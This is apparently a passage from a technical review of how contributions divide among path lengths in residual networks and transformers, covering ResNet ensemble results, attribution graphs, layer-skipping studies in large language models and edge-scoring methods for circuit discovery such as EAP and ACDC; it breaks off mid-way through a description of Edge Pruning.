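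Greff and colleagues propose that a block can keep working when its input changes because the blocks within a stage all estimate the same features, and each one refines the estimate it receives. Deleting a block therefore leaves a rougher estimate of those features, and moving a block within its stage does limited harm for the same reason. They tested this on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 ImageNet validation images, comparing the intermediate values in each stage with the values at its end. In the first three of four stages, the differences averaged close to zero and their spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage fitted the explanation less well, because its early blocks tended to underestimate the final values.

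Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View*, offer a simpler explanation for the deletion results. They treat each block as a small step in a continuous process, so skipping a step changes the result by roughly the size of that step. In a 54-block ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the outputs of most blocks were tiny compared with their inputs. The exceptions were the first blocks of the stages, where the resolution changes, and Veit and colleagues had found that deleting blocks that change resolution did the most damage.

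This account weakens deletion as evidence for an ensemble, because removing a small term from a sum does little harm whether or not the paths are independent. The number of surviving paths also predicts the damage poorly. In the model with a = 0.26, deleting 10 blocks leaves 8% of the 11-block paths and about 10% of the summed gradient, but the real network still classified around 80% of the images correctly.

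However, small block outputs do not rule out the finding about gradients. A block that barely changes its input will often have small derivatives too. When it does, long paths will be weak because they multiply many of these derivatives together.

### Depth, width and training

In the simple model, how the dominant path length grows with depth depends on how a changes with depth. If a stays at 0.26, the dominant length is always about a fifth of the depth, or 21 blocks in a network with 100. If a shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the dominant length grows only with √n, and if a shrinks in proportion to 1/n, it levels off.

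In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) proposed that the effective range grows more slowly than depth, but they did not measure it directly. They built shallow networks with several functions side by side in each block. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with 10 functions per block had 6.42% error, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two kinds of 110-layer ResNet with the same number of weights. They take this as support for the ensemble view. The result shows that a shallow network can match a deep one, but not that the deep network's long paths are unused. Depth still mattered in smaller models, where an 8-layer network with four functions per block had 9.28% error, compared with 7.75% for a 24-layer ResNet of the same size.

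Chang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the dominant path length might level off as networks get deeper. They trained ResNets of different depths and found that the average size of a block's output fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of blocks. If derivatives shrink in the same way, adding blocks would leave this length almost unchanged.

Dherin and Munn trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 without normalisation, scaling the blocks by a chosen factor instead. Unscaled networks with 100 or 1,000 blocks did not train at all. With n = 100 blocks, a factor of 1/√n gave an accuracy of 89.0%, the same as batch normalisation, while 1/n gave 87.5%. With 1,000 blocks, the two factors gave 86.8% and 81.5%. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n suppresses the longer paths too much. By their estimate, paths through k blocks have a total size of about 1/k! under this factor, so paths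 through at most three blocks would make up 98% of the whole. With 1/√n, the estimate becomes n^(k/2)/k!, which peaks near 10 blocks when n is 100. If they are right, paths longer than three blocks contribute to accuracy.

The network's width also affects how gradient size varies with path length. Wu and colleagues repeated the gradient sampling on ResNets with 101, 110 and 152 layers and again found much smaller gradients on longer paths. They then tested a wider network of their own with 17 residual blocks, a number chosen from the upper end of Veit and colleagues' range. Its gradients were more similar across path lengths, so more of the total would come from paths near the middle of the binomial distribution. The steep decay therefore occurs in particular thin, deep networks, not in all residual networks. Littwin and Wolf's model also predicts that width favours longer paths, since the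 quantity corresponding to a in their model grows with the number of units per layer.

The same model predicts that the dominant path length starts at less than half the depth and increases during training as the scaling factors in batch normalisation grow. Littwin and Wolf did see these factors grow, but only in a 10-layer network that sorted artificial data into 50 groups. The model also assumes that ReLU units switch on and off independently, which real units do not do. Veit and colleagues found the range of 5 to 17 blocks by sampling gradients from a trained network. If the prediction holds for larger networks, the gradient would have come from even shorter paths earlier in training.

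## Path length and depth in language models

In the image classifiers that Veit and colleagues studied, most of the gradient travelled along paths that skip most of the blocks. Transformers may behave the same way, but the evidence is less complete. Researchers have measured how much paths of each length contribute only in very small transformers and in the substitute networks used to build attribution graphs. In large language models, they have mostly studied layers, measuring how much each one changes the residual stream and what happens when the model skips it. A layer's effect combines all the paths through it, so these results only loosely constrain how much paths of each length contribute.

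### Paths through a two-layer model

In an attention-only transformer with two layers of 12 heads and frozen attention weights, one path bypasses every head, 24 go through one head and 144 go through two. Elhage and colleagues call a pair of heads on one path a virtual attention head, because the pair moves information like a single head with its own attention pattern.

They wanted to know whether the virtual heads matter together even if each one matters little. Ablating heads one at a time cannot settle this, because every head also lies on a path that contains no other head. They ran the model repeatedly instead:

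1. Run the model normally and record its attention weights, which every later run reuses.
2. Run it again, saving each head's output but adding nothing to the residual stream. Only the direct path now reaches the logits, and the saved outputs are what the heads produce from the token vectors alone.
3. Run it again, adding the outputs saved in step 2 in place of the heads' new outputs, and save the new ones. The logits now include every path through at most one head.
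4. Repeat with the newly saved outputs to include paths through two heads, and so on.

If each run of the model includes paths one head longer than the last, the change in loss (the prediction error that training minimises) between runs is the marginal effect of paths of the added length. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads would need 13 runs to cover its 2.3 × 10^13 paths. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, the virtual heads (paths through one head in each layer) had a fairly small marginal effect, even though they make up 85% of the paths when each layer has 12 heads. Single heads had a larger effect, especially those in the second layer.

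The method leaves out one kind of two-step computation. The same model contained induction heads, second-layer heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. After "Aunt Sally" has appeared once, an induction head can predict "Sally" the next time "Aunt" appears. It finds the right position using a first-layer head that marks each token with the one before it. This first-layer head affects the induction head's keys, and so its attention weights, which the method freezes. The path that carries "Sally" to the output therefore goes through only one head, although the computation used two. Elhage and colleagues also suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models, since the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers and the number of triples with its cube.

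### Testing paths in isolation

Dong and colleagues tested whether paths of a given length can make predictions by themselves. A network with L attention layers and H heads per layer has C(L, ℓ) × H^ℓ paths that go through ℓ heads, so adding heads per layer increases the share of long paths. With six layers and two heads per layer, 12 of the 729 paths go through one head and 496 go through four or more.

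Researchers trained six-layer attention networks with two or three heads per layer on three tasks: memorising random labels for 500 English sentences, sorting eight letters, and deciding which of ten points lie on the boundary of the set. After training, they summed the outputs of randomly chosen paths of a given length, normalised the sum and used it as the prediction. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 80%, 60% and 65% on the three tasks. Longer paths did little better than guessing. The path that bypasses every head carried no useful information, probably because it takes no input from the other tokens.

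Dong and colleagues' test supports the claim that short paths work better alone than long paths do, which is narrower than their conclusion that the transformer "relies almost exclusively on short paths". Long paths can do poorly alone and still be needed. Suppose the short paths give three possible answers scores of 3, 4 and 0, and the first answer is correct. If the long paths subtract 2 from the second answer's score, the full network gets the question right. The long paths alone give the first and third answers the same score, but without them the network would choose the second answer.

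They also give a theoretical reason why long paths would be weak. Heads average over positions, and repeated averaging makes the positions more alike. In a network of attention layers with no skip connections or MLP blocks, they prove that the differences between positions can shrink at a cubic rate. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.5 becomes 0.125 after one layer and 0.002 after two. When they removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, Albert and XLNet, the positions quickly became alike.

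The proof does not directly apply to paths inside an intact transformer. The cubic rate arises because each head computes its attention weights from vectors that are already similar. With skip connections, a head computes its weights from the whole residual stream, where the differences between positions remain. Dong and colleagues leave a tight bound for that case as an open problem.

### Path lengths in attribution graphs

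Ameisen and colleagues measured path lengths in attribution graphs, which cover MLP computation as well as attention. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. Let A be the matrix whose entry A(t, s) is the share of node t's input that comes from node s. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it, and the entries of A^i add up the strengths of all paths with exactly i edges. The influence of paths with at most ℓ edges is then

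P_ℓ = Σ_e B_ℓ(t, e), where B_ℓ = I + A + A² + … + A^ℓ.

Here t is the node for the predicted token, e runs over the nodes for the input tokens, and I is the identity matrix.

A small example graph has one input token, two features and one output. The output takes 20% of its input directly from the token, 30% from feature 1 and 50% from feature 2. Feature 1 takes all its input from the token, and feature 2 takes 60% from feature 1 and 40% from the token. The only path with one edge has a strength of 0.2. The two paths with two edges have strengths of 0.3 × 1 and 0.5 × 0.4, which add up to 0.5. The path with three edges has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3. The cumulative strengths are therefore P_1 = 0.2, P_2 = 0.7 and P_3 = 1, and the average path length, weighted by strength, is 2.1.

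For transcoders with 10 million features, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for the cross-layer type and 3.7 for the per-layer type, in which each feature contributes only to the MLP block of its own layer. A length of 2.3 means a typical path passes through one or two features between the input and the output. They list these numbers beside two graphs of one prompt, so the averages probably describe that prompt and not many prompts.

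Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths by merging repeated steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. When several layers strengthen the same signal, per-layer transcoders need a new feature in each layer, but one cross-layer feature can contribute to all of them. In the cross-layer graph, the whole chain became a few features in layer 1.

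The shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read, and one missing feature is less likely to break a chain, but the graph may misrepresent the model. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a feature for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph cannot show this. If the original model does work that way, the path length of 2.3 reflects how the transcoder divides up the computation, not how many steps the model takes.

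Both averages probably understate the number of steps for other reasons too. An edge between two features sums all the linear routes between them, including those through several attention heads, so the heads do not count towards the length. Error terms in these graphs have no inputs, so a path traced back from the output stops if it reaches one before an input token. Long paths are more likely to stop this way, so the average favours short ones. This effect is probably stronger for per-layer transcoders. In a pair of graphs for another prompt, 37% of the influence reached back to the input tokens with per-layer transcoders, compared with 61% with the cross-layer version. Finally, the graphs hold attention weights fixed. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the "Aunt Sally" example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph had direct edges from "Sally" to the output but did not show the search that found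 it.

### Late layers in large models

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, mostly on ten maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They divided the size of each layer's output by the size of the residual stream at that point. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

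Some decline would occur even if every layer did equally useful work, because the stream grows as layers add to it. If each layer added a vector of the same size in an unrelated direction, the ratio would fall gradually, from 0.22 at layer 20 to 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80, with no sudden drop. The direction of the outputs also changed where the drop occurred. Through much of the first half, layers tended to cancel part of what was already in the stream, and after the middle they tended to reinforce it.

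Csordás and colleagues then ran each prompt twice, skipping one layer in the second run, and recorded the largest change in the later layers' outputs over all tokens and prompts. Even by this measure, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, though these late layers were as important for the prediction as the early ones. In a variant, they skipped a layer only at earlier token positions and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

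Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions began to approach the final one at around the same layer where the other measurements changed. They conclude that the first half of the model gathers and combines information, while the second half makes largely independent adjustments to the next-token distribution.

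If so, a late layer contributes mainly through its direct edge to the output, and paths through two or more late layers contribute little. A path that matters could still be long, but most of the layers it passes through would have to be among the first 40. The skipping experiments do not show how much long and short paths each contribute within that half.

Extra layers still help. Across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues controlled for other factors related to size and still found that deeper models performed better. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) gives a possible reason. It finds that most layers do not build new abstractions out of earlier ones, and that the part of the loss that depends on depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Doubling the depth would then roughly halve that part of the loss, even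 if the added layers only made small corrections.

The weakness of late layers may also depend on how developers build and train models. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, link it to normalisation before each block, which lets the variance of the residual stream grow until deep blocks pass their input on almost unchanged. In their experiments, mechanisms that made interactions sparser tended to lower this variance and make the layers more distinct.

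### Similar states do not mean unused layers

Other researchers look at how much the residual stream changes from layer to layer. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define a score, D_eff, that estimates how many distinct states the stream passes through:

D_eff = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)).

L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average similarity between states k layers apart, and the sum runs over k from 1 to L − 1. The score is L if all the states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. Models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers scored between 1.15 and 2.30.

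Gahtan and colleagues show that accumulation alone produces such low scores, so they need not mean that almost every layer is redundant. Suppose every layer adds equally varied information that is unrelated to anything the other layers add. The state after layer 40 still contains everything from the first 30 layers, so the states after layers 30 and 40 have a similarity of 30/40, or 0.75. With L layers, the score in this ideal case is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2.

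Fifteen of the sixteen models they tested scored below this ideal, most by 20% to 44%, largely because the layers of real models add correlated updates. Gahtan and colleagues therefore warn against reading a low score as evidence that a model wastes its depth. The score also doesn't measure path length, since a stream can change slowly whether each update depends on one earlier layer or twenty.

### Model size and task difficulty

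Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the methods of Csordás and colleagues to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the layer at which a model switches from building up information to refining its prediction, and they locate it in three ways. The first uses the cosine similarity between layer outputs and the stream to find where the outputs stop cancelling parts of the stream and start reinforcing them. The other two use the logit lens to compare the prediction at each layer with the final one. One finds the layer where the KL divergence between the two predictions (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) falls below half its maximum, and the other finds the layer where their top five tokens overlap by more than 0.3.

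The table gives effective depth as a fraction of total depth for the instruction-tuned models. HellaSwag tests everyday language understanding, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and AIME 2024 is a much harder maths competition.

| Parameters | Layers | Cosine, HellaSwag | Cosine, GSM8K | Cosine, AIME 2024 | KL divergence, GSM8K | Top-five overlap, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
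| 7 billion | 28 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

On HellaSwag, the switch moved from layer 16 in the smallest model to layer 43 in the largest, but the cosine ratio stayed between 0.58 and 0.69, so larger models had more layers both before and after the switch. The ratio was no higher for competition problems than for school maths. Versions of the models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not switch later either. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models improve by reasoning over more tokens rather than by computing more deeply on each one.

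The stability is only approximate. The logit-lens ratios tended to rise slightly with model size, and the three methods placed the switch at quite different depths in the same model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the KL method placed the switch at layer 20 on HellaSwag and at layer 1 on GSM8K.

Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use more layers on harder questions, whether difficulty was measured by a maths benchmark's levels or by the number of reasoning steps needed. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree. They used short family stories in which a model must combine 2 to 10 relationships, such as working out that a son's sister is a daughter. The answer is always a single token, so all the computation they want to measure happens before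 one prediction. The earlier studies averaged over every token of longer answers, and many of those tokens may be easy to predict even when the problem is hard.

Curth and colleagues tested five families of models with up to 14 billion parameters. In several of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, correct answers to easy stories appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier than answers to hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also performed poorly. When the researchers patched the residual stream, they found that models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain of relationships was longer. Models finetuned on the task showed clearer effects. Curth and colleagues describe the evidence for ordinary pretrained models as limited, and most of their patching results rest on about 30 stories per setting.

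Their results weaken the claim that depth use never adapts to difficulty, but they do not show that the extra layers form longer paths, because a model might need more layers to collect separate facts that it then combines in one step.

### Strong paths through weak layers

Paths through the layers can produce most of a transformer's output even if skipping any single layer does little. Suppose each of 80 layers increases the residual stream by 2% without changing its direction. Skipping one layer then reduces the output by about 2%, but the direct path, which bypasses every layer, supplies only 1/1.02^80, or 21%, of the output. Paths through one, two or three layers supply 72%, and longer paths supply the remaining 7%.

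Cancellation can hide even larger contributions. A layer whose paths add 10 to the correct answer's logit and subtract 9.8 from it has a net effect of only 0.2. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, developed a way to measure such paths separately. They move the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real input. At each point along the line, the derivative of the output splits exactly into one term per path, as it does in a residual network. Adding up a path's terms along the whole line gives its contribution:

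C = ∫ (∂A_L/∂A_(L−1)) … (∂A_1/∂A_0) (∂A_0/∂α) dα.

A_l is the activation of the path's neuron in layer l, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The contributions of all paths add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline. This splits the output of a non-linear network exactly, which Veit and colleagues' expansion did not do, although the contributions depend on the choice of baseline.

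Liu and colleagues applied the method to a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One neuron was highly active on images of the digit 3 but had little net effect on the score for "3", because the 16,384 paths from the neuron to that score included strong positive and strong negative ones that nearly cancelled. These paths were similar in strength to those leading to "8" and "9", where the neuron had large net effects. Grouping the paths by the neurons in the next layer hid much of this cancellation, so even measuring individual edges would have missed much of it.

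Layer-skipping experiments in language models have the same limitation, and backup heads can make it worse by compensating for a missing layer. Liu and colleagues can find the strongest paths without listing them all, but they ran the search on plain MLPs, in which every path has the same length. These networks had up to 12 layers of 128 neurons and about 10^28 paths. As of October 2026, no published work appears to have measured directly, without a substitute network, how contributions divide among path lengths in a large language model.

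## How edges are scored and how the scores are distributed

A language model has too many paths to score one by one, so most measurements of concentration start from its edges. Researchers score edges in several ways, and the choice affects which edges rank highest and how quickly scores decline down the ranking.

Each method can be applied to a small example in which an edge carries a single number instead of a vector. The edge's value is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The other edges into the same node add a total of 1 on each prompt, so the node receives x = 4 on the clean prompt and x = 0 on the corrupted one. The node is the model's output, and x is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. With only two possible answers, the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is 0.982 at x = 4 and 0.5 at x = 0.

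### Patching each edge

Activation patching scores an edge by

M(clean run with the edge set to its corrupted value) − M(clean run),

where M is a metric of the model's performance. If M is the probability of the right answer, patching the example edge lowers it from 0.982 to 0.5, so the edge's score has an absolute value of 0.482.

Patching each edge separately requires one run per edge. Syed and colleagues found that this took too much compute for two tasks in GPT-2 small, so they tried it only on a smaller model. The scores are exact effects, but they do not add up to the model's output. If three edges in a row form the only path that carries the answer, patching any one of them destroys the whole effect. Each edge then scores 100%, so the total is 300% and each edge accounts for only a third of it.

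### Gradients instead of runs

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same effect from a gradient. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

(a′_u − a_u) · ∇_v M,

where a_u and a′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v M is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. In the example, the gradient at x = 4 is 0.982 × 0.018, or 0.0177. Multiplying by the change of −4 gives −0.071, about a seventh of the true effect.

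One backward pass is enough to score all edges because a node's input is a sum. Changing an edge into v has the same effect on M as making the same change to v's input, so all edges into v share one gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 possible sources (the token vector, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks) and 445 inputs. Each of the 32,491 scores is the product of one of 157 differences and one of 445 gradients.

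Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

(a′_u − a_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v M(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)).

Here e and e′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and k runs from 1 to m. With m = 1 the formula is EAP. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. In the example, if x moves evenly from 0 to 4, the gradients at the five points are 0.214, 0.140, 0.076, 0.038 and 0.018. Their average is 0.097, which gives a score of −0.388.

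A related method, relevance patching, replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. Li and Subramani report that it needs one backward pass.

### Scores from the vectors themselves

Ferrando and Voita score edges without a corrupted prompt. Each node in their graph is the sum of the vectors from its incoming edges, y = z_1 + … + z_m. For an attention edge, z_j is the vector that a head copies from one position, multiplied by the attention weight.

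The simplest score would be the length of z_j, but length ignores direction, so a vector that the others cancel out would still score highly. Ferrando and Voita instead measure how close each vector comes to the sum:

proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z_j − y‖, 0),

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. An edge's importance is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all edges into the node. In the example, the edge that carries 3 has a proximity of 4 − 1 = 3, and the remaining input of 1 has a proximity of 4 − 3 = 1. Their shares are 75% and 25%. If the two values were 6 and −2, their lengths would still give 75% and 25%, but proximity would give 100% and 0. An edge that pushes against the sum can therefore drop out of the distribution altogether.

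These shares add up to 1 at every node, so an edge that supplies 75% of a minor node scores the same as one that supplies 75% of the output. Ranking all edges by this score would therefore not rank them by their effect on the prediction. Ferrando and Voita instead start at the output and trace backwards, following only edges above a threshold. They report that this takes 5 seconds on 50 examples of a task for which Conmy and colleagues' activation-patching search needed 8 minutes.

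The table gives the number of model runs for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. The last row applies to Ferrando and Voita's graph, which has different edges, but the number of runs in that row does not depend on how many edges there are.

| Method | Runs for one pair of prompts | Runs for 1,000 pairs | Size of the example edge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 32,493 forward | 32.5 million forward | 0.482 |
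| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2,000 forward, 1,000 backward | 0.071 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 6 forward, 5 backward | 6,000 forward, 5,000 backward | 0.388 |
| Information flow routes | 1 forward, no corrupted prompt | 1,000 forward | 75% of the node's input |

### Saturated gradients

EAP underestimates the example edge because the probability is close to 1 on the clean prompt, where its curve is almost flat. The same happens inside a head that puts nearly all its attention on one token, since small changes to its queries and keys barely change its attention weights. Changing the metric can remove part of the problem. If M were the logit difference x instead of the probability, EAP and activation patching would both give −4, because x is a linear function of the last node's input.

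Using KL divergence as the metric can also make every EAP score zero. The divergence between the patched and original next-token distributions is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. EAP-IG avoids this by taking gradients at blended inputs. However, *Beyond Patching* notes that KL divergence weights all shifts in probability equally, which can make EAP-IG miss components that matter because they work against the right answer.

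Saturation can lead to a low score for an edge that the model depends on. On the verb-agreement task with the keys and the cabinet, Hanna and colleagues found that every method except EAP gave a high score to the edge from the token vector to GPT-2 small's first MLP block. A circuit for that task must include this edge to be faithful.

### Errors in size and rank

Gradient estimates can also be too large. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with activation patching on a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. The two sets of scores were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the researchers concluded that EAP overestimated the importance of edges by about a factor of two. The worst outliers were all edges from the token and position vectors. When the researchers moved these edges gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the metric changed quickly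 at first and then more slowly, so extrapolating from the initial slope gave too large an estimate.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the non-linear response of the network downstream of the patched component. If δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the error is

½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder.

The reliability score is the size of the first correction term divided by the size of the gradient estimate. A score near 1 or above means that the error may be as large as the estimate. For the example edge, the correction is −0.136 and the estimate is −0.071, so the score is 1.9. Adding the correction to the estimate gives −0.207, still less than half the true effect. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.481, which almost exactly matches the true effect.

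Errors like these change the ranking of the scores as well as their sizes. When Zhang and Wang corrected the scores, they recovered the attention heads of known circuits more accurately on two benchmark tasks, naming the recipient of a gift and completing a span of years. Their correction needs extra backward passes for each component, so they apply it only to components with poor reliability scores.

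In all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with activation patching, higher than EAP's. But EAP ordered the full list of edges more accurately. EAP-IG did better mainly among the top 50, which matter most for a small circuit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, recommends treating such rankings as proposals to check by intervention.

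A share curve adds up the sizes of the scores, so it needs accurate sizes as well as a good ranking. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that EAP and EAP-IG capture the order of edges better than their actual effects. A curve drawn from these scores could therefore be too steep or too flat even if the order were perfect.

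Methods can also agree that scores are concentrated but disagree about where. *reward-lens* (2026) compares two methods on reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Direct attribution measures what each component adds to the final score, and patching measures how much the score depends on the component through every route. On a pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, one 32-layer model gave these top three components:

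| Rank | Direct attribution | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP block 31: 5.60 | MLP block 0: 30.31 |
| 2 | MLP block 30: 1.90 | MLP block 1: 11.53 |
| 3 | MLP block 29: 0.91 | Attention block 0: 6.09 |

Scores fall steeply in both lists, with the top score five or six times the third, but the lists share no components. The late MLP blocks that scored highest in direct attribution had almost no effect when patched. This comparison used a single pair of answers and covered whole blocks, not edges.

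### Averaging over prompts and positions

Syed and colleagues average each edge's score over a set of prompt pairs, which can flatten the distribution. Suppose a model has ten edges, and on each of ten prompt pairs a different edge scores 10 while the other nine score 1. The top edge holds 53% of the total on every pair, but after averaging, every edge scores 1.9 and holds 10%.

Averaging scores over prompts can also make them look more concentrated. An edge that scores +5 on half the prompts and −5 on the other half averages to zero unless the researcher takes absolute values first. Two papers that both report average absolute scores may therefore be using different quantities, depending on whether absolute values were taken before or after averaging.

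Summing scores over token positions has similar effects, because an edge may matter at one position and not at others. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each head a separate node at every position. A head at a later position then connects to each earlier one through query, key and value edges. To score one of these edges, the method replaces only that query, key or value with its corrupted version, computes how the head's output would change, and estimates the effect of that change on the metric.

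Draye and colleagues ranked attention components both for individual prompts and for whole tasks, and the comparison between their models was much the same with either ranking. They compared the number of components needed to reproduce a behaviour, so this does not show how much averaging changes a share curve.

### Measured distributions

Syed and colleagues plotted histograms of EAP scores for three tasks. When GPT-2 small had to name the recipient of a gift, most edges scored close to zero. Edges in the circuit identified by earlier researchers tended to score further from zero, and only six edges outside that circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. For comparison, Hanna and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.80 for GPT-2 small on this task.

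They also split the scores by the type of head each edge starts from. Edges from heads that copy the recipient's name to the output had mostly negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference. Edges from heads that lower that name's logit had mostly positive scores. Edges from heads with other roles, such as finding repeated tokens, had scores centred on zero, even though these heads belong to the circuit. The strongest scores thus came disproportionately from heads that act directly on the answer.

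Draye and colleagues come closer to a share curve, but for components within an edge. They built attribution graphs for GPT-2 small and asked which attention heads carry the effect of one feature on another. They scored each head by how much the total effect drops when all paths through that head are cut. A path through two heads counts towards both, so the scores need not add up to the total effect. They averaged the cumulative curves over the edges of ten pruned graphs, for ordinary GPT-2 small and for a version trained to use sparse attention. To reach 90% of the score, the ordinary model needed 3.4 times as many heads as the sparse version and 16.1 times as many key–query pairs, each of which links two token positions through one head.

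These ratios show that the ordinary model's curve is flatter, but not how flat it is. One of their case studies gives a rough idea, using the connection between features for "large" and the output "small" in the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is'. The key–query pairs that supplied 80% of the absolute score were spread over more than 40 of the 144 heads in the ordinary model, compared with five in the sparse model. The ordinary model's attention was therefore only moderately concentrated for this connection.

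Scores can also cluster in a few layers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* used EAP-IG to study how Qwen3-4B chooses between sooner and later rewards. The scores of the top-ranked components peaked sharply at layer 24, with a second peak at layers 31 to 35, and the pattern held however many top components the researchers counted. Activation patching on a different set of prompts pointed to the same layers. The attention blocks of layers 21 and 24 and the MLP blocks of layers 31 and 35 had clearly larger effects than the rest. These results are for whole layers and blocks, so they do not give the shares of individual edges.

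These three studies plotted histograms, cumulative curves and per-layer totals of their scores but did not fit distributions to them. Only the histograms of Syed and colleagues cover edges between heads and MLP blocks. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle mention a "long tail" of weak nodes and edges in passing. As of October 2026, no published work appears to have tested whether a transformer's edge scores follow a power law, a lognormal or some other distribution, so there is no basis yet for calling them power-law.

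The label "heavy-tailed" can mislead even when the counts are available. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced 4,065 features in a model trained on data from individual cells, and applies the label to the number of edges per feature, not to edge scores. The 72 features with more than 1,000 edges were 1.8% of the total. None had more than 2,138 edges, so together they held between 5% and 11% of the 1,393,850 edges. Under an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail, the top 1.8% of features would hold about 9%.

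### From edge scores to path scores

Even exact edge scores would not determine how contributions divide among paths. Suppose nodes A and B each send 50 units of effect to node M, which sends 50 units each to nodes C and D. All four edges score 50. If M passes everything from A to C and everything from B to D, two paths carry 50 units each and the other two carry nothing. If M mixes its inputs evenly, all four paths carry 25 units each.

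Both cases are possible in a transformer because edges carry vectors. M can write what it received from A in one direction and what it received from B in another, and C may read only the first direction. An edge score adds up the effects of all paths through the edge, so researchers can't use it to distinguish these cases. They have to patch or trace combinations of edges instead.

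## How few edges reproduce a task

Edge scores show which connections matter most, but not how many a model needs to produce a behaviour. Researchers find that number by testing the faithfulness of circuits of different sizes. Most have used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, in which the model must name the recipient of a gift. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the right answer is "Mary". The usual metric is the logit difference between the two names. The corrupted prompt either swaps the names, so that "John" becomes the right answer, or uses three unrelated names.

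### Three ways to choose the edges

The simplest procedure keeps the edges with the highest scores:

1. Score every edge once, for example with EAP or EAP-IG.
2. Rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k.
3. Run the model with corrupted values on all other edges and compute the faithfulness.
4. Increase k until the faithfulness reaches a chosen target.

Conmy and colleagues proposed a greedy search called Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which tests edges one at a time and works back from the output:

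1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. At the output node, give one incoming edge its corrupted value and measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's.
3. If the divergence rises by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Test the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node upstream and continue until every node has had its turn.

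The threshold τ limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. If τ is 0.001, a thousand removals could together raise the divergence by almost 1.

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts all the edges together:

1. Give each edge a mask value z between 0 and 1. The node at its end receives z times the clean value plus (1 − z) times the corrupted value.
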